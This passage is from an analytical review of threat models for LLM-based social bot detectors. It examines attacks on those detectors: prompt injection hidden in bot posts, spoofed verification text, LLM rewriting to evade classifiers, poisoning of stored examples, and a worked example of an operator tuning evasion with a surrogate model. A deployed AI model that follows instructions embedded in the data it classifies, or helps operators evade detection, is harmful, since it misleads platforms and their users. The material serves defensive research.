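# Threat models for bot detectors that use language models: manipulating the content, the instructions and the model

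## How a language model judges whether an account is a bot

A social bot is a social media account where software controls all or most of the posting or following. Operators have used bots to spread disinformation, interfere in elections and distribute phishing links. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to tell bots from people. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) cites an estimate that bots made up 9–15% of Twitter users in 2017.

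Some recent detectors use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary language. These detectors either put an account's data into a prompt, which is the text the model receives, or train the model further on such data. The model then labels the account "bot" or "human". Whoever runs the account writes much of the account's data, and can therefore rewrite posts to look human or hide instructions to the model in them. A threat model sets the standard for judging the detector by stating what such an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can do, and what resources the attack takes.

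### The evidence, and the detectors before language models

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *TwiBot-20*, divide the evidence about an account into metadata, text and network. Metadata are the numbers and categories in the profile, such as the follower count or whether Twitter has verified the account. Text covers posts and replies, and the network is who follows the account and whom it follows. A detector is a function that takes all three and returns 1 for a bot or 0 for a human. The account's operator chooses its posts, its self-description and which accounts it follows, but the platform records the creation date and other people decide whether to follow the account.

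*TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes detection research as a sequence of methods that bot operators learned to evade. Early detectors computed features from an account's profile and timeline and gave them to a standard classifier, so operators tampered with those features. Text-based detectors used neural networks, and later pretrained language encoders, to turn posts into vectors for a classifier to separate. Operators responded by mixing posts stolen from real users with their malicious ones. Graph neural networks (GNNs) then classified an account from its own features and those of its neighbours in the follow network. By 2023, some bots were following and unfollowing accounts strategically. Language models are the next step in this contest between detectors and operators.

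### One classification, step by step

Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, a study published in August 2026, print the prompt of their detector. It works like this:

1. A script writes the account out as plain text: username, follower and following counts, whether the profile has a background image, verified status, creation date, location and self-description. The posts come next, each behind a short label.
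2. In front of this the script places an opening instruction, which casts the model as an expert on Twitter bots and asks for one word, Human or Bot.
3. Behind the data it places a closing instruction, which repeats the question.
4. The model replies, and the script records the word as 0 or 1.

With ⊕ for joining two strings end to end, the whole prompt is

prompt = prefix ⊕ data ⊕ suffix, where data = metadata ⊕ posts.

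The suffix repeats the task after the data because an account's posts can run very long. Orenstein and Birman call this the sandwich technique and found that it kept the answers accurate on large inputs. They also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, to zero so that the same prompt should always produce the same answer. The model receives each account's data once and cannot request more.

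The ⊕ in the formula simply joins strings, so the model receives one continuous text. Only wording and position separate what the detector's builder wrote from what the account's operator wrote.

### Examples in the prompt, or training

The prompt above is zero-shot, meaning that it describes the task but contains no solved cases. A builder can also add in-context examples, which are other accounts with their correct labels, without changing the model. In instruction tuning, the builder trains the model further on triples of an instruction, an input and the correct output. This changes the model's parameters, so the effect of the training persists in later use.

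Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Bot Say?*, compared the last two methods and began the line of work that Orenstein and Birman continue. They made five predictors out of each model:

- metadata only (follower, following and tweet counts, verified status, years active);
- text only, which in the prompts they print means the self-description and not the posts;
- metadata and text together;
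- the account's neighbours, five at most, in random order;
- the same neighbours, in order of their similarity to the account.

A majority vote of the five gave the verdict.

The tests used 1,183 accounts from TwiBot-20 and 340 from TwiBot-22, two public datasets that the same research group had built. With 16 in-context examples, Mistral-7B, a small open model, reached an accuracy of only 0.609 on TwiBot-20 and 0.582 on TwiBot-22. After instruction tuning on 1,000 annotated accounts, it reached 0.804 and 0.671. The best system, a tuned version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), reached 0.899 and 0.769.

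The best older detectors in the comparison reached accuracies of 0.876 on TwiBot-20 and 0.755 on TwiBot-22, so the advantage was about two points on the first and one and a half on the second. The paper's headline gain of "up to 9.1%" is a relative gain in F1 score, which combines the share of bots caught with the share of flagged accounts that are bots. The reduction in labeled data is more impressive, since the supervised detectors had roughly 8,000 and 700,000 annotated accounts to learn from.

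The network was the most informative input on TwiBot-20. Tuned ChatGPT scored 0.767 from the self-description, 0.812 from metadata and 0.890 from neighbours in random order, nearly matching the full vote. But the printed prompts label each neighbour as a bot or a human. A platform would have such labels only for accounts it had already judged, so 0.890 is probably optimistic for a deployed detector.

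Feng and colleagues report the accuracy of BotPercent, an older detector that combines several methods, on TwiBot-20 before any attack as 0.845 in one table and 0.755 in another. The size of any drop under attack depends on which figure is right. They also found that the probability tuned ChatGPT assigned to its answers differed from how often those answers were correct by about 0.2 on average, which is large if moderators want to act only on confident verdicts.

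### Accuracy, and what it hides

Three measures recur in this literature. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bots that the detector labels as bots. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human accounts that it labels as bots. Accuracy is the share of all accounts that it labels correctly.

Orenstein and Birman drew 2,000 accounts at random from TwiBot-20, 1,000 bots and 1,000 humans, and ran three small open models on them without any tuning. On a balanced set like this one, accuracy is the plain average of two success rates:

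accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2.

Llama-3-8B, for instance, correctly identified 993 of the 1,000 bots and 823 of the 1,000 humans, an accuracy of 0.908.

| Model | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Accuracy about six months later | Lowest possible accuracy if only bots change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.908 | 0.993 | 0.177 | 0.849 | 0.412 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.893 | 0.865 | 0.080 | 0.795 | 0.460 |
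| Mistral-7B | 0.520 | 0.045 | 0.006 | 0.512 | 0.497 |

The last column follows from the formula. An attacker who alters only bot accounts can push the TPR to zero but can't change the FPR, which depends only on the human accounts, so accuracy can't fall below (1 − FPR)/2. Gemma's accuracy of 0.46 under attack is only a little worse than a coin toss, even though it misses every bot. The TPR therefore shows the effect of the attack more clearly than accuracy does.

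Mistral answered "human" almost every time, so it caught only 45 of 1,000 bots and its accuracy was 0.520. An attack that helps bots evade detection could lower that accuracy only slightly, so a small drop would not show that the model is robust.

The balanced set also makes the detectors look more useful to a platform than they would be. If 10% of accounts were bots, which is within the 2017 estimate, Llama would flag about 99 bots and 159 people among 1,000 accounts. A platform would find it very hard to defend that false positive rate of 0.177 to its users, although the rate is tolerable in a benchmark.

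When Orenstein and Birman repeated the attack-free test about six months later, Gemma's TPR had dropped from 0.865 to 0.649. They suspect updates to the models, but all the experiments ran on a local machine, so someone would have had to download new files or change the surrounding software. Whatever the cause, an attack effect of a few points deserves little weight next to a drift of six to ten points.

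### Old accounts and old models

Feng and colleagues collected the TwiBot-20 dataset between July and September 2020. It contains up to 200 recent tweets for each account and labels for 11,826 accounts. Five paid annotators looked at each account for signs such as repeated tweets, unoriginal content and links to phishing or advertising, and four of the five had to agree. When fewer than four agreed, the research team decided the label by sending the account direct messages or by discussing it. If Twitter had verified an account, the team labelled it human before any of these steps.

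The labelling rule counts every verified account as human, and the detectors' prompts state whether the account is verified. A model that treats verification as a sign of a human will therefore be right on every verified account. Some of the clean accuracy must come from this shortcut, but neither detection study measures how much.

TwiBot-22 is far larger, with 860,057 accounts labelled human and 139,943 labelled bot. Experts judged only 1,000 of them. Hand-written rules and trained classifiers labelled the rest, and the resulting labels agreed with the experts on 90.5% of a held-out sample. Feng and colleagues compare this with 80% for TwiBot-20, but that 80% was the score an annotator had to beat on control questions, not a measured accuracy of the labels. Because roughly one label in ten is open to dispute, small differences between detectors on TwiBot-22 mean little. The published precision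 and recall for the 340 test accounts in the 2024 study fit an even split between humans and bots, unlike the full dataset. Labelling every account human would give an accuracy of 0.5 on an even split and 0.86 on the full dataset.

There is a puzzle in the two sets of results. Llama-3-8B, a small model with no examples and no tuning, scored 0.908 on accounts from TwiBot-20. LLaMA2-70B, an older model almost nine times its size, managed 0.661 on the same dataset with 16 examples and a vote of five predictors, and even tuned ChatGPT stopped at 0.899. The samples differ, and Orenstein and Birman supplied the posts where the 2024 prompts supplied a self-description. (How many posts is unclear. They count more than 3 million tweets for 2,000 accounts, and at 200 per account there should be at most 400,000.)

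Another possible explanation is data leakage. TwiBot-20 appeared in 2021, so the models trained in 2023 and 2024 may have seen it. Orenstein and Birman's earlier *Poster* on the same experiments concedes that this could inflate the baseline, but maintains that the relative effect of attacks and defences stays valid. That holds only if attacks reduce the contributions of memory and judgement equally. If a model partly recognises an account from its training data, rewriting the posts removes both that recognition and the evidence for judging the account, and the measured drop in performance combines the two effects.

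Newer data are hard to get because X (formerly Twitter) has ended its research access. These studies also include no models later than 2024, so they don't show how well a current model would do on either dataset.

### Bots that run on language models themselves

The accounts in TwiBot-20 predate ChatGPT. The survey *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older bots, which follow scripts and fixed rules, with bots that use a language model to write personal posts fitted to their context. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for the newer kind. GPT-2, a small, early language model, encodes the profile text. A second network takes in numbers from the profile, the sequence of original posts, retweets and replies, and the scores of two tools that estimate whether a machine wrote a text.

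TRACE-Bot classified 98.46% of test accounts correctly on Fox8-23, a collection of real accounts, and 97.50% on BotSim-24, whose bots come from a simulation. LMBot, an earlier detector based on a language model, scored 89.7% and 48.5%. But CACL, an older graph-based system, scored within half a percentage point of TRACE-Bot on both datasets.

A more informative test by Wang and colleagues removed parts of the input. Profile data alone gave 98.46% and 99.00%, as good as the full system or better. Posts alone, even with the two tools for machine-written text, gave 82.2% and 79.5%. Profile data may have done so well partly because of how the dataset was collected. The human accounts in Fox8-23 come from four older datasets, so a field such as the creation date could reveal which dataset an account belongs to rather than whether it is automated. The collection method less easily explains the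 weaker results for posts, which are the evidence an operator can change most easily.

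## What a threat model of a bot detector specifies

Researchers can show that a detector is robust only against an attacker with particular aims and means. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) builds its threat model from the attacker's motivation and capabilities. For a bot detector, these divide into the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, possible actions and cost.

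### What the attacker wants

Usually the operator wants bots to pass as human. It matters a great deal how many. Llama-3-8B caught 993 of 1,000 bots when nobody was attacking it, so an operator with 500 similar accounts would expect three or four to pass. If the detector's errors were independent, the chance that at least one account passes would be 1 − 0.993⁵⁰⁰, or about 97%. An operator who needs a single live account to send a phishing link has almost succeeded before attacking anything. An operator who needs 250 accounts to push a hashtag has no chance without an attack. (Accounts that run on the same script resemble each other, so real errors would cluster and the 97% is probably too high.)

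Barreno and colleagues call both of these integrity attacks, because something harmful gets through as a false negative. They contrast them with availability attacks, which usually work through false positives, as when a merchant wants a security system to block a competitor's customers. On a social platform, an attacker might similarly try to get a critic's account flagged as a bot. The attacker can't write the critic's posts, but can make bots follow the critic, which changes the evidence for any detector that uses data about an account's neighbours.

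Attackers can also use false positives to waste defenders' time. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, studied systems that collect reports of security threats from social media and other open sources. They generated fake texts that a specialised classifier accepted as relevant 97% of the time and ChatGPT-4o 75% of the time. Enough of these texts would give analysts more alerts than they could check. A moderation team that reviews flagged accounts by hand has the same weakness.

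An attacker might also want the detector to give no answer at all. Orenstein and Birman include attacks that provoke a refusal or make the model run out of room for its reply. The consequences depend on what the platform does with an account that has no verdict. If it leaves such accounts online, a refusal helps the operator as much as a "human" verdict would. If it sends them to a human reviewer, the operator gains some time and the platform's review queue grows. Orenstein and Birman's formal criterion for a successful attack doesn't capture this difference, because it requires the answer to change from "bot" to "human" and has no value for a missing answer.

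The last question about goals is whether the attacker cares which account succeeds. Barreno and colleagues call an attack targeted if it concerns one particular input and indiscriminate if any of many inputs would do. Someone trying to save one account with 100,000 followers is running a targeted attack. The owner of 500 interchangeable accounts can run an indiscriminate one and drop the accounts that fail.

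### What the attacker knows and sees

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, write the attacker's knowledge as a list of four items:

θ = (training data, features, learning algorithm, learned parameters).

A white-box attacker knows all four. An attacker who lacks the training data and the parameters can collect similar data, train a surrogate model on it, and prepare the attack against the surrogate, hoping that it transfers to the real detector. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker has some knowledge of the system. Anyone attacking a bot detector knows its purpose and must have some idea of which parts of an account it reads, or they wouldn't know what to change.

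For an LLM-based detector, the list needs a fifth item, the prompt, including any solved examples in it. An attacker may know some of these items but not others. If a platform uses an open model such as Llama-3-8B, anyone can download the exact parameters, while the prompt stays private. Calling the detector "black-box" is then a guess that the bot's operator won't bother to download the model.

Access means what the detector returns when the attacker tries an input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two cases. In a score-based attack, the model returns a confidence score, and the attacker can change the input step by step to lower it. In a decision-based attack, the model returns only the label. Even so, according to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

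A bot operator often has less than either. The platform doesn't announce its verdicts, so the operator sees only whether an account has disappeared. That is still feedback, and *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) observes that any feedback, even a message refusing a request, lets an attacker map what a system accepts. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of boundary the system uses may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space. Knowing the learning algorithm can reduce that to a few well-chosen probes. But a suspension arrives late, uses up the account and may have another cause, such as complaints from users. Survival is ambiguous too, because the detector may not have checked the account yet.

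Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate how much the attacker knows, and a white-box test gives the worst case, but actual attackers may be much cruder. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that someone had altered to evade it by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. The sample leaves out attacks that fooled the detector completely, so sophisticated attacks may also have occurred. The study still shows that a threat model should include simple tricks as well as the strongest attack a researcher can devise.

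### Evasion as a constrained problem

Knowledge and access determine how well an operator can search for a successful change. The search itself has a simple form. Let x be the account as it stands and F(x) the set of accounts that the operator could turn it into. Let φ be the script that writes an account out as text for the model. The operator looks for an altered account x′ such that

- x′ is in F(x);
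- detector(φ(x′)) = human;
- value(x′) ≥ v, so the account still does enough of its job;
- cost(x, x′) ≤ b, the operator's budget.

Orenstein and Birman's criterion leaves out the value condition. It compares only the two verdicts, so an operator could meet it by deleting all the spam from a spam account to make the account look human.

Much research on machine learning attacks simplifies the problem by treating the input as a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and looking for a small change to the numbers that would flip the classifier's answer. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this feature-space attack from a problem-space attack, which has to produce a real object. The two are nearly the same for images, since an attacker can set each pixel independently, but they differ for software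 because there may be no working program with the desired features.

Bot accounts fall somewhere between images and software in how directly an attacker can change them. An operator can put almost any text in a post, so changing the text is about as direct as changing pixels. The follower count is easy to edit in a feature vector, but to add 5,000 followers to an actual account, the operator needs 5,000 other accounts to follow it.

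Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that a problem-space attack has to state. With bots in mind, they come to this:

1. Available transformations: what the operator can add, delete or edit.
2. Preserved semantics: what has to survive the change, such as a link or a political claim. Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of tests that the original and the altered object must both pass in the same way.
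3. Plausibility: whether a person who inspects the account would find it normal.
4. Robustness to preprocessing: whether the change survives ordinary clean-up before the model sees it. A trick that relies on unusual characters fails if the platform replaces them with standard ones.

Their attack then minimises a score, which for two classes is f = h_bot − h_human. Each h measures how well the object fits its class, and the attack succeeds when f falls below zero. With a language model, the two h values could be the probabilities the model gives to the words "Bot" and "Human". The attacker searches for the sequence of available transformations that gives the lowest f while satisfying the other three constraints.

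Real changes also have by-products, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If an operator buys followers to make an account look popular, the follower count looks more human, but the purchased followers also become the account's neighbours, and they may well be known bots. The attacker generally can't predict whether side effects will help or hurt the attempt to evade detection.

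According to two theorems in the paper, a problem-space attack is possible only if some permitted change to the feature vector would fool the classifier. If the attacker can also produce every permitted change to the vector with real transformations, an attack certainly exists. An attacker can come close to meeting this extra condition with text, but is far from meeting it with account age. This is a good reason to expect attacks through posts first, though the theorems don't cover how hard an attack is to find.

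To show that the constraints don't make attacks impractical, Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted working code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. They only added code, so the malicious functions stayed intact. The resulting apps evaded a leading malware classifier and a hardened version of it, and each took a few minutes on average to make. Bot operators do something similar when they mix posts stolen from real users into their spam and leave the spam itself unchanged.

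Biggio and Roli warn against another habit from image research, looking for the smallest change that works. A bot operator has no reason to keep a rewritten post close to the original wording, as long as readers still get the message. They therefore recommend measuring performance at increasing attack strengths and plotting the result as a curve. For bots, strength could be the share of posts rewritten or the number of follows changed.

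### Who controls each input

The set F(x) depends on who controls each piece of data that reaches the detector. The table also covers training labels, stored examples and the model's weights (its learned parameters), which influence a verdict but don't belong to the account being examined.

| Channel | Who controls it | What a change costs the operator | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post text | Operator | Very little to write; possibly some of the message | When the detector next reads the account |
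| Profile text, picture and location | Operator | Very little | When the detector next reads the account |
| Account age | Platform | Waiting, or buying an old account | Slowly, or at purchase |
| Follows | Operator | One action per follow; bulk changes may look suspicious | When the detector next reads the network |
| Followers | Other account holders | Attracting, buying or running other accounts | As followers arrive |
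| Timing of posts | Operator | Little to schedule; posting less often reduces reach | As new activity builds up, if the detector reads times |
| Training labels | Annotators, platform or dataset builders | No direct access; the operator has to mislead whoever labels | After the next training run |
| Retrieved examples | Whoever maintains the store | Getting a misleading account into the store | When another account's prompt includes the example |
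| Model weights | Model developer and platform | A breach, or getting the platform to install a tampered model | From installation, for every account |

The cost column ranks the channels but contains no figures. Orenstein and Birman give a similar ranking, also without figures. They call text easy to rewrite, metadata relatively static and hard to fake, and network connections costly to establish. But they also count the self-description and location as metadata, and the operator can edit both in a minute, so their description of metadata fits only part of the category.

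The last column follows a distinction that Barreno and colleagues made in 2006 between causative attacks, which influence training, and exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and look for mistakes the system already makes. These are now more commonly called poisoning and evasion. Changes to posts, profile, network or timing are evasion when they affect the verdict on the account itself. Changes to training labels or weights are poisoning. Poisoning can work even with slight influence over training. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a spam filter useless with access to 1% of its training messages.

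Retrieved examples don't fit this division well, because the attacker changes stored data without any training. The effect is closer to poisoning, since one bad example can distort the verdicts on many other accounts.

NIST replaces the two-way split with six capabilities. An attacker may control the training data, the model, the data the model receives in use, or the source code, and may be able to send queries. The sixth, which NIST calls "label limit", is whether the attacker can also choose the labels of training samples. This is important for bots because an operator writes posts that may end up in a training set, but somebody else decides whether to label them "bot" or "human".

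NIST also keeps separate taxonomies for predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, and generative AI, which produces text or other content. The predictive taxonomy covers evasion, and the generative one covers prompt injection. An LLM-based bot detector is a generative model used for prediction, so a designer who consulted only one taxonomy would miss relevant attacks.

### What "LLM manipulation" changes

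Orenstein and Birman offer the only taxonomy covered here that is specific to LLM-based bot detectors. It has three classes: content manipulation, which alters the Twitter content to mislead the model's reasoning; LLM manipulation, which "modifies the prompt, not the content"; and mixed manipulation, which does both.

The definition of LLM manipulation is misleading, as their own formulas show. In the notation used earlier for the detector's prompt, the two main attacks are

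rewriting: prefix ⊕ rewritten data ⊕ suffix

injection: prefix ⊕ data ⊕ injected text ⊕ suffix.

The builder's prefix and suffix and the model's parameters are the same in both. The injected text appears where the account's data goes because the operator posted it. "LLM manipulation" is therefore a change to the content, and it alters the prompt only as any new post would. A platform that took the name literally might guard its prompt template and model files, which the attacker doesn't touch.

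Mixed manipulation has the same problem, because an operator has no access to the prompt instructions and can only add their own instructions to a post. Orenstein and Birman left this class out of their detailed analysis because its effects resembled those of LLM manipulation alone. One would expect this if injection alone already pushes accuracy close to its lowest possible value, as it did for two of their three models.

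They also make three assumptions about the attacker, all of them reasonable as a starting point:

- The attacker has black-box access, like a customer of a commercial model who sees only inputs and outputs.
- The attack is single-shot, meaning that the model reads the account once and there is no conversation.
- The attack happens at the time of use, so training data and weights are out of scope.

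The black-box assumption lets a bot operator see the detector's outputs, as customers of a commercial model can, but operators don't see the outputs of a platform's detector. It also denies the operator access to the model's internals, even though all three models in the study are free to download. Orenstein and Birman apply the assumption to the defender too. They set aside defences that need the model's internals because these conflict with black-box access, but a platform that runs an open model has access to the internals whatever the attacker can see.

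"Single-shot" describes one classification well, but not an operator who loses 50 accounts in March and writes the next 50 differently in April. The operator can use what they remember about the earlier accounts, even though the model has no memory of them.

### Evidence, instructions and what the model has learned

It is more useful to divide attacks by what the attacker changes in the process that leads to a verdict. Content manipulation changes the evidence, so the model still classifies the account as a bot or not, but does so from posts, a profile, follows or activity that the account's operator has altered. Prompt injection changes the instructions, so the model stops doing its assigned task or does it by the attacker's rules. Model manipulation changes what the detector has learned or stored, so it can affect accounts that the attacker never touched.

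Content manipulation and prompt injection can both arrive in a post, but they differ in the role the text plays once the model reads it. *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), describes a model's input as a system prompt, a user's message and pieces of data. An injection is text that an attacker places in the message or the data, constructed so that the model treats it as an instruction with high authority. If it comes in through the data, as a bot's post does, the injection is indirect. The survey's summary of AI companies' documents puts retrieved documents and text quoted inside a user's message in the lowest tier, with no authority to instruct the model, so under the companies' own rules a post should never direct the detector.

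Damianakis and Psounis also separate injection from jailbreaking, which tries to get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. "Human" is an acceptable answer for a bot detector, so training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't specifically teach it to resist an injection that asks for that answer.

Two thought experiments help to classify an attack. Imagine a model that never mistakes data for instructions. If the attack would still work on it, the attack changes the evidence; if it would fail, it was an injection. Then imagine the detector judging a different account, one that the attacker hasn't altered. If the verdict on that account has changed, the attacker has changed what the detector has learned or stored. (Bots that follow a stranger are an exception, because they alter the evidence about the stranger.)

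Some cases are less clear-cut:

Suppose a bot's profile contains the text "verified human account". This is content manipulation, because the text is a false statement about the account and contains no instruction. A model that keeps instructions and data perfectly separate could still treat the statement as true, as it could a false location, and a poor detector might classify the account as human.

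The same words appear in the layout that the script uses for Twitter's own verification field. They are still false evidence, but the model may now mistake them for a statement by the platform. Damianakis and Psounis classify injections that imitate a more authoritative source as structural spoofing. This text contains no request, so it remains content manipulation under the definition used here. As with many injections, though, the remedy is for the builder to mark clearly which text came from the account.

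A post might state a general rule, such as that any account discussing a certain football club belongs to a human. The rule is worded as a claim about the world. If the model weighs it as one more claim by the account, it is evidence, but if the model adopts it as the standard for its decision, the account's operator has changed the task and the post works as an injection. The same sentence could affect two models differently, so wording alone is not always enough to classify an attack.

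A bot's posts can begin as content manipulation and later act as poisoning without any edits. This happens when the bot passes as human and the platform later stores it as an example of a human account. Shafee and colleagues describe this chain in their threat-reporting systems, where a text that fools the classifier can enter the training set and corrupt the next version of the model.

A real person may write a joke instruction to AI systems in their profile. The text may look just like an attack, even though there is no bot and no evasion. A detector that treats every embedded instruction as proof of automation will flag this person, so a threat model has to consider the false positive rate even when the attacker does not care about it.

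### A worked example: 500 accounts and only suspensions to learn from

An operator might run 500 accounts that promote a link and want as many as possible to stay online for a month, no matter which ones. This is an indiscriminate integrity attack, and the right measure of the detector is the share of the 500 accounts that it catches.

The operator knows from published research that detectors read posts, profiles and sometimes the follow network, but doesn't know which model or prompt this detector uses. The operator can edit posts and profile text, change whom the accounts follow and reschedule their activity, but can't change the accounts' creation dates, the platform's labels or the model's weights. Each account has to keep posting the link. The operator's only feedback is which accounts the platform suspends.

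That feedback allows a few rough experiments. Suppose the platform would normally suspend 40% of these accounts within a month, and that a new writing style would reduce the figure to 30%. These numbers and the ones below are only illustrative. The operator keeps the old style on 250 accounts and uses the new one on the other 250. The expected result is 100 suspensions against 75. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it, is

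√(0.4 × 0.6 / 250 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 250) ≈ 0.042.

A gap of ten percentage points is more than twice the standard error, so the operator would probably notice the improvement, but would lose 175 accounts in the process. An improvement of five points would be hard to distinguish from chance. If the operator tried ten styles on 50 accounts each, the standard error for comparing any two would be almost ten points, and the operator would miss most real differences. When a platform removes linked accounts together, suspensions also come in clusters, which weakens the evidence further. The operator could not carry out a decision-based attack that needs hundreds of answers for one input.

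But the operator can also learn from a surrogate, such as an open model with a guessed prompt, and can query it as often as their hardware allows. The sensible strategy is to try hundreds of variations on the surrogate, pick one or two that work well, and use real accounts only to test whether those transfer to the platform's detector. Limiting feedback from the platform slows this final test but not the search on the surrogate.

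Changing the style is worthwhile only if the operator gains more than it costs. Suppose a surviving account is worth 10 units to the operator and a suspended one nothing. An account is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 units on average with the old style and 0.7 × 10 = 7 with the new one, so the operator should be willing to pay up to one unit per account for the rewriting. But if the new style is so bland that fewer people click on the link, a surviving account might be worth only 8 units. The average then falls to 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, and the operator is worse off despite evading the detector more often. The two styles are worth the same on average when the new one lowers the value of a surviving account by about 14%.

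The same operator might try prompt injection, which could avoid that loss by leaving the promotional posts unchanged. But if all 500 accounts carry the same instruction, the platform can find them all with an ordinary text search once a moderator notices one. The operator would need to vary the wording across accounts and again rely on the surrogate to check that each version works.

In a fair test of a detector against this operator, the attacker would prepare changes on a different model with a different prompt, and could make a second attempt after seeing which accounts the platform removed. The altered accounts would still have to promote the link. Giving the attacker the detector's labels or scores would make the test stricter, but it would then measure resistance to an attacker who knows more than this operator.

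## Rewriting posts so that the detector reads a human

Text is the easiest evidence for an operator to change, and a language model can do the rewriting. The operator gives the model a bot's text, asks for a version that a real person might have written, and publishes the result. Feng and colleagues tested four ways of rewriting text against their own detectors and two older ones. Orenstein and Birman reused three of these methods and added one.

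### Five ways to rewrite a text

The simplest method is zero-shot rewriting, in which the operator gives a language model the bot's text and a one-sentence request to make it sound like a genuine user. The operator needs no examples and no knowledge of the detector.

Imitation, which both studies call few-shot rewriting, adds a search step. A retrieval tool finds the genuine users' texts most similar to the bot's text, and the model rewrites the bot's text in the same style. The operator therefore needs a collection of human accounts to copy from.

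Repeated revision, or "classifier guidance", uses a surrogate classifier, f, which gives each text a score between 0 (human) and 1 (bot). The model sees every version so far with its score and writes the next one:

tᵢ₊₁ = LLM(tᵢ, f(tᵢ), …, t₀, f(t₀)),

where t₀ is the original. Feng and colleagues ran five rounds. In the sample prompt that they print, the original text scores 0.68 and a later version 0.26. Because the prompt carries the whole history, the model reads 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 texts over five rounds, where zero-shot rewriting needs it to read one. The operator also needs labelled accounts to train the surrogate.

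In a fourth strategy, the tool retrieves similar texts from both humans and bots, and the model describes how the two groups differ in style. In response to a separate prompt, the model then rewrites the bot's text using that description as a guide.

Orenstein and Birman add feature guidance. They extract features such as sentiment and topic from the bot's content and tell the rewriting model to pay attention to them, because these features may reveal the bot. The model returns a post with a different tone or emphasis, and possibly a different subject.

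The two studies changed different amounts of text. Feng and colleagues describe rewriting posts, but the prompts they printed are for rewriting the account's self-description, and they also trained the surrogate, a version of the language encoder RoBERTa, on self-descriptions. Orenstein and Birman rewrote almost 200,000 posts. They had 1,000 bots with up to 200 posts each, so that would be nearly everything the bots had written.

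### A tuned detector loses little

Feng and colleagues used LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT to rewrite posts in attacks on five-predictor detectors built on tuned ChatGPT. For comparison, they included BotPercent and BotRGCN, a graph neural network. The table gives accuracy on TwiBot-20.

| Writer and strategy | BotPercent | BotRGCN | Description and metadata | Neighbours, random order | Neighbours, by similarity | Vote of five |
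|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.862 | 0.890 | 0.884 | 0.899 |
| LLaMA2, zero-shot | 0.716 | 0.735 | 0.859 | 0.889 | 0.867 | 0.885 |
| LLaMA2, imitation | 0.689 | 0.732 | 0.862 | 0.886 | 0.852 | 0.883 |
| LLaMA2, repeated revision | 0.650 | 0.722 | 0.835 | 0.868 | 0.805 | 0.850 |
| LLaMA2, style differences | 0.689 | 0.728 | 0.872 | 0.890 | 0.881 | 0.891 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.680 | 0.719 | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.894 | 0.896 |
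| ChatGPT, imitation | 0.675 | 0.708 | 0.879 | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.890 |
| ChatGPT, repeated revision | 0.649 | 0.702 | 0.860 | 0.890 | 0.888 | 0.886 |
| ChatGPT, style differences | 0.661 | 0.716 | 0.855 | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.877 |

The vote of five lost an average of 1.7 percentage points of accuracy over the eight rewrites, or about 20 of the 1,183 test accounts. The predictor that reads the description and metadata lost no accuracy on average, because some rewrites raised it. The table omits the predictor that reads only the description, which would have tested rewriting most directly.

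Repeated revision by LLaMA2 did the most damage, especially to the predictor that lists neighbours in order of similarity. That predictor's accuracy fell from 0.884 to 0.805, although the attack did not change the neighbours. It orders them by comparing their text with the account's own, so a new description can change the order, which probably explains some of the loss.

Over the five rounds, ChatGPT lowered the surrogate's score further than LLaMA2 did, but the vote of five still scored 0.886 on ChatGPT's revisions, compared with 0.850 on LLaMA2's. Doing better against the surrogate therefore didn't mean doing better against the real detector. Feng and colleagues suggest that a language model may recognize traces of its own writing, which would make ChatGPT's rewrites easier for a ChatGPT-based detector to catch.

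The paper's abstract reports a much larger fall of "up to 29.6%" in the performance of existing detectors. This is the relative fall in BotRGCN's F1 score, from 0.766 to 0.539, caused by changing which accounts the bots followed. A University of Washington press release credited the 30% reduction "particularly" to rewriting, but rewriting alone never cut BotRGCN's F1 by more than 6.7%.

Feng and colleagues' comparison between old and new detectors also mixes units. They report average accuracy drops of 10.9% for BotPercent, 7.7% for BotRGCN and 2.3% for the vote of five, but the first two are relative drops and the third is in percentage points. In points, the drops are about 8.2, 5.7 and 2.3. These averages also include the follow edits. From rewriting alone, BotRGCN and the vote of five each lost 1.7 points.

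That leaves BotPercent as the only evidence that language models resist rewriting better than older detectors, and its column is doubtful because all of it may belong to RoBERTa. The clean accuracy here is the lower of the paper's two figures for BotPercent, and both it and the F1 of 0.731 exactly match the paper's scores for RoBERTa. The first version of the paper by Feng and colleagues has the same clean figures in its attack table, so the revision didn't correct them. The table also marks follow edits as having no effect on BotPercent, which would make sense for a RoBERTa classifier that reads only text, but BotPercent uses network data, according to the paper.

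Even this doesn't make the numbers fit. If an attack changes only bots, and the detector judges each account separately, the attack can change only the number of bots caught, TP. With B bots in the test and FP humans wrongly flagged,

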